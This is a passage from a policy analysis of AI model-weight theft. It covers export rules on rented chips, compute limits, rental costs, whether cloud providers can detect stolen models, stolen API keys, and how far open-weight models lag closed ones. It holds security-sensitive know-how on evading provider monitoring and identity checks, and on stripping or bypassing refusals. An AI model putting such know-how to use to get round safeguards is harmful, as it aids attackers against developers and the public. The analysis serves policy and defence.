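BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it also cited for putting the rule into force without first asking for comments, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It is unclear whether the act covers remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate such access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not passed it. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the bill, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" in such cases.

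The government can argue that it is regulating chips, as it always has, and only considering what they are used for. That seems reasonable when a supplier knows before shipping that a data center will serve Chinese companies, but it is harder to accept when a chip has been in the same rack for two years and the only change is that its owner signed a different customer. WilmerHale also finds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licences for current operators would lift.

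BIS has also claimed that part of the ban has applied since 2023. A rule from that year forbade unlicensed exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now maintains that this always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company bought them or used more than half of their computing power remotely. It has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, many companies in the region will probably be surprised, since the 2023 text didn't mention rentals and BIS had not enforced it that way.

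A court could narrow the rule or strike it down, and Congress could settle the matter by passing the bill. According to Latham & Watkins, the current Senate version defines remote access partly by its use for training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or repressive surveillance. A thief who only runs a finished model does not fit that definition well.

### What 12 million TPP comes to

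An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips. ChinaTalk uses a more exact TPP and gets about 760. The limit for newer accelerators can be calculated the same way. Nvidia gives the GB300's speed as about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the limit | Copies of Kimi K3 they could hold, as people run it now |
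|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | 750 | 23 |
| H200 | 16,000 | 750 | 46 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 20 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 25 |

At the earlier estimate of one to five frontier agents per GB300 and an eighth of that per H200, 750 H200s run about 90 to 470 agents, and 200 GB300s run 200 to 1,000. The limit therefore allows a customer with newer chips about twice as many agents. By TPP, a GB300 counts as not quite four H200s, but it runs as many agents as eight. TPP measures arithmetic, while the number of agents also depends on memory and on how well the chips work together.

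A restricted customer with a frontier-sized model can therefore run hundreds of agents before anyone needs a licence, but probably not the thousands that count as running a model at scale. The limit is close to that boundary, and ChinaTalk concludes that it is low enough to cover large deployments as well as training runs. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule was looser. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, its exemption for small orders allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

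The boundary moves if the model is smaller or more efficient. Artificial Analysis measured 57.5 agents per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 200 GB300s could run 11,500 agents, which is well into the range of running at scale without exceeding the limit.

### Whose rentals the rule leaves out

Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which have a combined TPP of 512,000, about 4% of the limit. A Chinese or Russian group that rented that many abroad would not by itself trigger the licence requirement. It might push a data center over the limit if other restricted customers were already using nearly 12 million TPP there, and the operator would then have to apply for a licence or turn a customer away.

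An operator has to know which of its customers count as restricted to tell whether it is under the limit. So in principle the ownership checks apply to small customers too, and they would catch a group that openly gave an address in Moscow. But the checks only establish where a company has its headquarters and who controls it, not what it runs.

Customers from everywhere else fall outside section 744.24, whatever they rent. The German extortion gang could rent a thousand H100s in Frankfurt, if it had the money, and the data center's supplier would not need a licence because of the gang. The same is true of a lone person in Brazil, because the new licence requirement for Brazil covers chips going there, not chips that Brazilians rent elsewhere.

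The rule also does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia is outside it for now. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay the country's supply of computing power for frontier AI by a little over a month by the end of 2028. That delay would matter in a race between states, and it would also hamper a Chinese lab that stole a model to speed up its research. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and expects some computing power to keep reaching Chinese firms through intermediaries, as investigators suspect happened with Megaspeed.

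### What providers must know about their customers

The United States came close to requiring identity checks for rented computing in general. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, as a January 2021 executive order had directed. The main concern was foreign hackers who rented American servers to launch attacks. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

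BIS had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later, and it appears never to have taken effect. The Institute for Security and Technology still describes stricter customer checks as something the Remote Access Security Act would bring. So a data center in Virginia must obey sanctions but has no duty under the export rules to find out whether a Chinese company controls its customer, while one in Johor has to find out if it wants to keep buying American chips.

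Even the 2024 proposal would not have covered a thief from Ohio, since it applied only to foreign customers.

Most providers do some checks on customers because they want to get paid. Large cloud companies generally ask for a payment card or a signed contract, limit how many accelerators a new account can use, and review requests for more. A request for 32 H100s from an unknown customer would probably lead to questions, but mainly about credit and fraud. Checks vary much more among small rental companies and marketplaces where owners of spare GPUs rent them to strangers, and some of these ask for little beyond a way to pay.

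There may also be several companies between the customer and the building. One owns the data center, another owns the servers, and a third, often the smallest, rents them out to customers by the hour. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (Robson, 2025) describes how operators who only housed other people's servers used to assume that export controls weren't their concern. It advises them to know which GPUs are in the building, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose.

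### What renting costs

Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for 32 H100s, or $2 per chip per hour. Other providers' prices differ, and newer chips cost more, but this rate is enough to estimate what different thieves could afford.

| What the thief rents, at $2 per chip-hour | Per hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s, one copy of Kimi K3 | $64 | $1,536 | $561,000 |
| 128 H100s, one copy of a model with 10 trillion weights | $256 | $6,144 | $2.2 million |
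| 750 H100s, the limit in the November rule | $1,500 | $36,000 | $13 million |
| 1,500 to 8,000 H200s, a thousand frontier agents | $3,000 to $16,000 | $72,000 to $384,000 | $26 million to $140 million |

The last row is too low if anything, because an H200 usually rents for more than an H100.

Renting puts the hardware within reach of people who couldn't afford to buy it. Buying 32 H100s costs $1.1 million, which would rent them for nearly two years. A month's rent is about $46,000, which some people could raise by selling a car and emptying a savings account. With $1 million, a ransomware gang could spend four weeks renting as many chips as the November rule allows a restricted customer. Buying that many would cost $25 million.

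Running thousands of agents for a long time is expensive even when the chips are rented by the hour. One victim paid the Dark Angels gang a $75 million ransom, which a thousand frontier agents would use up in six months to three years. Few providers have thousands of idle H200s to rent to a stranger. Chips in those numbers are rented through deals that are hard to hide, like Oracle's five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, which Oracle cancelled in early November after US officials objected.

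### Could a provider notice a stolen model?

Without looking inside a customer's servers, a provider knows the name on the account, the source of the money, and the number of chips and hours used. It can also measure how much data goes in and out and how much electricity the chips draw. From this it can often tell a large training run from ordinary inference, because training keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging results for weeks.

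A cloud provider can't easily tell which large model a customer is running. A customer running a stolen model on 32 H100s looks much like one running Kimi K3, which anyone may download. Both copy a terabyte or two of files to the servers, fill the chips' memory and then send text back and forth.

Suppose a large cloud company has 10,000 customers running models of this size, and one of them has stolen weights. Suppose also that its monitoring system flags a thief 90% of the time and an honest customer 1% of the time. The system would flag about 100 honest customers and probably the thief, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would identify the thief. For half the alerts to be correct, it could flag only about one honest customer in 10,000. The accuracy of real monitoring systems is unknown, since there is no public record of a provider catching a stolen frontier model this way.

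A provider that owns its machines could often look inside customers' servers, which would help it find a stolen model. But customers keep medical records, bank data and unreleased products on rented servers on the understanding that the provider won't read them. US privacy law limits when a provider may hand over what customers store. Some cloud services also keep data encrypted while the chips work on it so that the provider can't see it. Weakening these protections to find one thief would be a serious loss of privacy for every customer, and companies with secrets would probably be the first to object.

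Researchers' proposals, such as Heim's checks on identity and large-scale use or Banerjee's secret passphrase, mostly avoid reading customers' data. Heim's checks would expose a fleet of thousands of agents much sooner than a single copy. A developer could also give cloud providers a digital fingerprint of its files, so that they could look for a match without seeing anything else. This method would catch only exact copies and would still require providers to scan what every customer stores.

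A tip from the developer would narrow the search far more than any of these. If the developer discovers a theft within days, it can tell the large providers roughly what size of model to look for and when the files might have arrived. The police can then ask a court for access to particular accounts instead of watching all of them. This works only if the developer notices the theft and the thief uses a provider that cooperates.

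### Hijacked accounts

Identity checks do little to stop a thief who uses someone else's account, because the real owner has already passed them. The groups that Google's analysts found on companies' cloud servers would look to a provider like established customers that had begun to use more GPUs. Under the November rule, they might look like American companies.

Victims usually learn that something is wrong from their bill. A small business would probably notice the cost of 32 H100s within a week or so, but a company that already spends millions a month on computing might not.

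Other criminals don't steal the weights but instead steal access to a model that its developer is already running. They need the victim's key, a string of characters that lets a program use the model at the owner's expense. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a key stolen, and the theft was worth about $600,000 in model use. Less careful organizations can't count on protecting their keys better than a group that studies AI risk.

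At the $8 per million output tokens that Puri gives for GPT-4.1, $600,000 buys 75 billion tokens, enough for a thousand agents to write day and night for 17 days. The sixteen H200s that ran Kimi K3 at 147 tokens a second would need 16 years to generate as many. Newer frontier models can cost several times more, and providers also charge for the text agents read, so the true number may be far smaller. Even at $50 per million, $600,000 would buy 12 billion tokens, enough for the same thousand agents to write for nearly three days.

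Stolen access lets a thief use a model at a scale that would take a great many chips with stolen weights, because the developer supplies the chips. But the thief is subject to the developer's refusals and logs, and the owner of a stolen key can cancel it as soon as the theft is discovered. If the weights themselves are stolen, the developer can only ask the owner of the servers running them to switch the servers off, once someone has found them.

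## Whether the barrier grows or shrinks with time

The chip counts and prices in this report so far are from late 2026. A model stolen today should get cheaper to run as chips and software improve. But each new frontier model has tended to need more hardware than the one before, so a thief who wants to keep up with the newest models may face rising costs.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

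Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize an Epoch AI report that tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over the past three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

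If the average price decline of 13-fold a year held for two more years, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $60 (10,000 ÷ 13² ≈ 59). But that rate may not hold for any one level of performance. The price falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a level, but only 4.7-fold a year once the level is two years old. At the slower rate, the $10,000 task would still cost about $450 after two years.

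The figure also describes test questions, which differ from the long agent tasks that worry people most. Developers may train their models to do well on famous tests. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that prices fell faster on tests without randomized elements, which suggests that some of this training is happening. Prices also fell unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the price barely moved between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply in the middle of the year.

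These are also the prices companies charge, which may differ from what the computing costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that AI companies also sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in prices.

### What a thief with old weights gains

Someone who runs stolen weights pays for chips and electricity but not the developer's premium, so they save nothing when that premium disappears. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* tries to separate this part of the fall in inference prices from technical progress. It looks at open-weight models, which any company can host, and takes the lowest price any host charges, on the theory that competition has pushed it close to cost. Competition stops lowering the price once it reaches that point, while technical progress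 can continue.

Much of the technical progress that lowers running costs comes from new models, so it doesn't help a thief with an old one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's models try to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A thief holding GPT-6 Astra would have missed that saving. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) finds the same pattern on ordinary tests. It links falls in the average cost of a correct answer, including failed attempts, to new model releases, and finds that common techniques for getting more out of an existing model rarely saved much.

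The thief does benefit from cheaper chips. Rahman (2024) puts the long-run improvement in chip performance per dollar at around 30% a year. Newer chips are also better suited to running agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power ran about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Multiplying 1.3 by 1.8 gives a rough 2.3-fold yearly improvement in agents per dollar for a thief who keeps moving to newer chips.

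| What improves | Yearly improvement | Cost of the $10,000 task after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per dollar | 1.3-fold | $5,900 |
| Arithmetic per dollar, and agents per unit of arithmetic | 2.3-fold | $1,900 |
| Everything, for a level of performance already two years old | 4.7-fold | $450 |
| Everything, at the average rate | 13-fold | $60 |

The 2.3-fold row probably overstates the gain in agents. Rahman's trend predates 2026 hardware prices, and part of the gain came from the industry's move to GB300-class chips, a jump that may not happen again. Export rules also restrict those chips most tightly. A thief who bought H200s and kept them would gain nothing from newer chips.

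Better serving software would add to these savings. Some improvements, such as smarter ways of grouping sessions, help almost any model. Others work for only one model design, so a thief would have to write them without outside help. If general improvements doubled a machine's output over the two years, the $1,900 would fall to about $950, still about sixteen times the $60 implied by the average trend.

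The thief could also replace the stolen model with a cheaper one of equal ability once one appeared. If the cheaper model is open-weight, the price of a fixed level of performance falls nearly as fast for the thief as for everyone else, but the thief's access to that performance no longer depends much on the theft.

### What the newest model needs

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen, but running frontier models had become more expensive because larger models and longer reasoning outweighed lower token prices.

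Published models have grown quickly. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Kimi K3, released two years later, has seven times as many. At eight bits per weight, the Llama model takes up 405 GB and fits on one server with eight H100s. Kimi K3, at four bits, barely fits on one server with eight B300s. The smallest practical machine is still a single server because memory per chip has grown 3.6-fold and Kimi K3 uses half as many bits per weight, but it must now be a server of the newest kind. Halving the bits again would reduce quality, so another sevenfold increase in size would probably require more chips.

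The hardware needed to run closed models may be growing faster than that needed for open ones. Stewart reports that the memory shipments behind Li and Bye's estimate of 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro could run only 30 to 60 million on Claude Fable 5. On these figures, an agent on Fable 5 needs roughly 30 to 60 times as much hardware, although the two models came out about two months apart.

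Harder tasks also use more tokens. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short hacking tasks, whereas the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million over 15.4 hours. Larger token budgets also help existing models handle longer tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by the research firm Lyptus in which GPT-5.3 Codex, given two million tokens, could handle hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could handle tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours.

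This growth would delay a thief with a slow machine more than it delays the developer. Most of an agent's tokens are text that it rereads. But even if the model wrote only one in twenty of the 73.1 million tokens, the writing alone would take two and a half days at 16.8 tokens a second, the speed that one session of Kimi K3 reached on sixteen H200s. The 73.1 million figure doesn't show how token use changes for a fixed task, though, because older models couldn't break into the network at all, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

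The cost of running a stolen model, which Ord thought would hold a thief back, is rising, but so is the training cost that the thief avoids. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, cites Epoch AI research that found the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

### More chips and more buyers

According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A small group of chips is easier to hide when there are more chips in the world. If the past year's 4.6-fold growth continued, a fleet of fixed size would fall to a twentieth of its present share of the world's capacity in two years.

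Rules that limit arithmetic also weaken as each unit of arithmetic can run more agents. The November rental rule's limit lets restricted customers run roughly 200 to 1,000 frontier agents on GB300s. If the number of agents per unit kept growing by a factor of 1.8 each year, the same limit would allow about 600 to 3,100 agents of the same model by late 2028, which can count as running it at scale. A larger model would cancel some or all of that increase.

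Thieves have to compete with the AI companies for chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Spending at both companies is growing faster than chip sales, and Epoch AI says that demand "continues to outstrip supply". The shortage raises prices, which a gang buying 32 chips can absorb. It is a bigger problem for someone who needs thousands, because large customers have often reserved the supply years ahead.

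High-bandwidth memory remains the main bottleneck. The companies that make it also make ordinary computer memory from much the same materials, so demand for one raises the price of both. Tom's Hardware reported that energy and computing hardware prices rose sharply in 2026.

The memory shortage affects the poorest thieves most, because their cheapest way to run a model like Kimi K3 is a server with a lot of ordinary memory, which makes up most of the server's price. The barrier for a lone person therefore probably rose in 2026, even though the price per test question fell. It should come down again if memory makers catch up with demand.

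### Wider access and higher peaks

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the same progress can help weak and strong actors at once. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on training:

*performance = algorithmic efficiency applied to (money × arithmetic per dollar)*

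The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year, so those with the biggest budgets keep discovering new abilities first. Suppose a model needs a certain performance to find serious software flaws on its own. At first only the largest developer can train a model that good. A few years later a mid-sized company can, and eventually a private person can too, but by then the largest developer has a much better model.

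The paper is about training, but the distinction also applies to running a model. A thief who wants one particular ability benefits from the access effect, so the barrier only delays them. A thief who needs to match the best model must keep up as the best models improve, which takes money as well as chips. Stealing weights lets both kinds of thief skip the wait for cheaper training. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage and the publication of weights among the ways around their model's assumption that people can use only what they train themselves.

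Whether staying ahead helps defenders depends on the kind of harm. Companies with better models could find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Even if the models stopped improving, the companies could run more copies than an attacker. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where a very good model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

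An earlier three-step account described access to frontier AI capabilities spreading over years, but it now spreads much faster. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within about a year. So a lone person who steals a model too large for any affordable machine may do nearly as well by waiting for a smaller one.

### How long a stolen model beats a free one

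A stolen model is worth more only until a free, open-weight model catches up. Researchers have measured that lag in several ways.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a closed model on public sale matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index and the day the open-weight model's files became public. Epoch AI has a similar index. Mozilla, a nonprofit that campaigns for open models, compared the length of task that models can finish, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

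AISI tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index in October 2026.

| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on December 3 |
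| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 175 days when its weights came out |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus | Open-weight models, hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The hacking results agree fairly well, though the tests differ. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI found the larger gap in simulated attacks with many steps, but it trusts that figure less because it had only a few such tests.

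The lag sets a limit on how long the theft pays:

*months ahead of free models = lag + months the theft came before release − months needed to get the model running*

If a group steals a model on the day of its release and takes a month to set it up, a lag of 6.5 months leaves it 5.5 months ahead in hacking. If it steals the model three months after release, its lead is 2.5 months. A group that needs half a year to find enough chips has almost no lead left, so chip scarcity can destroy most of the value of a theft through delay alone. The same scarcity then affects anyone who wants to run the free model.

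A lead of a few months can still be a large advantage. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably finish was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model 6 to 7 months ahead can reliably finish tasks about two and a half times as long. The strongest models released since that estimate have beaten the trend.

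A lead can determine whether an attack on a particular target succeeds. GPT-6 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every run it completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no human defenders, and a fault in its router made the attack easier than AISI had intended, so a real company might be harder to take over.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get an equally good model without the safeguards. Theft removes that time, because the thief has the same model on the same day. This may be the largest advantage that theft gives an attacker, and a thief who looks for flaws in one program at a time needs at most a few copies of the model to use it.

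Free models can also be much cheaper to run than the closed ones they match. On short hacking tasks that both could solve reliably, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents a task and Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50. These are advertised prices, so the gap in computing costs may be smaller. Still, someone who had stolen Opus 4.5 would have had good reason to switch, though V4 Pro did worse on long attacks.

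The gap is wider for people with little hardware. In Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best one that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below. A stolen frontier model wouldn't fit on a single-GPU machine either, so it wouldn't help the machine's owner.

### When free models stop catching up

Companies publish weights by choice and may stop. Epoch AI's list already includes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which customers can use only through a service, although Alibaba publishes smaller models. Releases could also slow down. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93 within a month because no better free model had come out. If one company led the field and released a model every 12 months instead of every six, the average lag would grow by three months even if each release caught up just as far.

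Moonshot expects about that change if it loses all its rented chips abroad. Export controls could therefore keep a stolen American model worth having for longer, by slowing the companies that give comparable models away. They would also make the thief's chips harder to get. For a small group that needs 32 chips, the longer lead could easily matter more than the added difficulty of getting them.

Developers might also remove dangerous skills from their models before publishing them. Training a model to refuse does little, since AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo it easily, and AISI's own testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Leaving material on hacking or viruses out of the training data should be harder to reverse, because the model never learns it. A free model could then match a stolen one on general tests but stay years behind on the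 skill a terrorist wants. The lag in hacking is already longer than the lag in general ability, though the measurements don't show that developers caused this on purpose.

The measured lag also starts on the day a closed model goes on sale, but a thief inside the developer's network could steal the model before then. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A model stolen three months before its release would stay ahead of free models for three months longer, and one that the developer judged too dangerous to release might stay ahead for much longer.

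Closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI said that its measurements couldn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. A lag of six or seven months in October puts GLM-5.3 at about the level closed models had reached in March or April, around the time of those jumps. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, which may have closed the gap or stalled where GLM-5.3 did.
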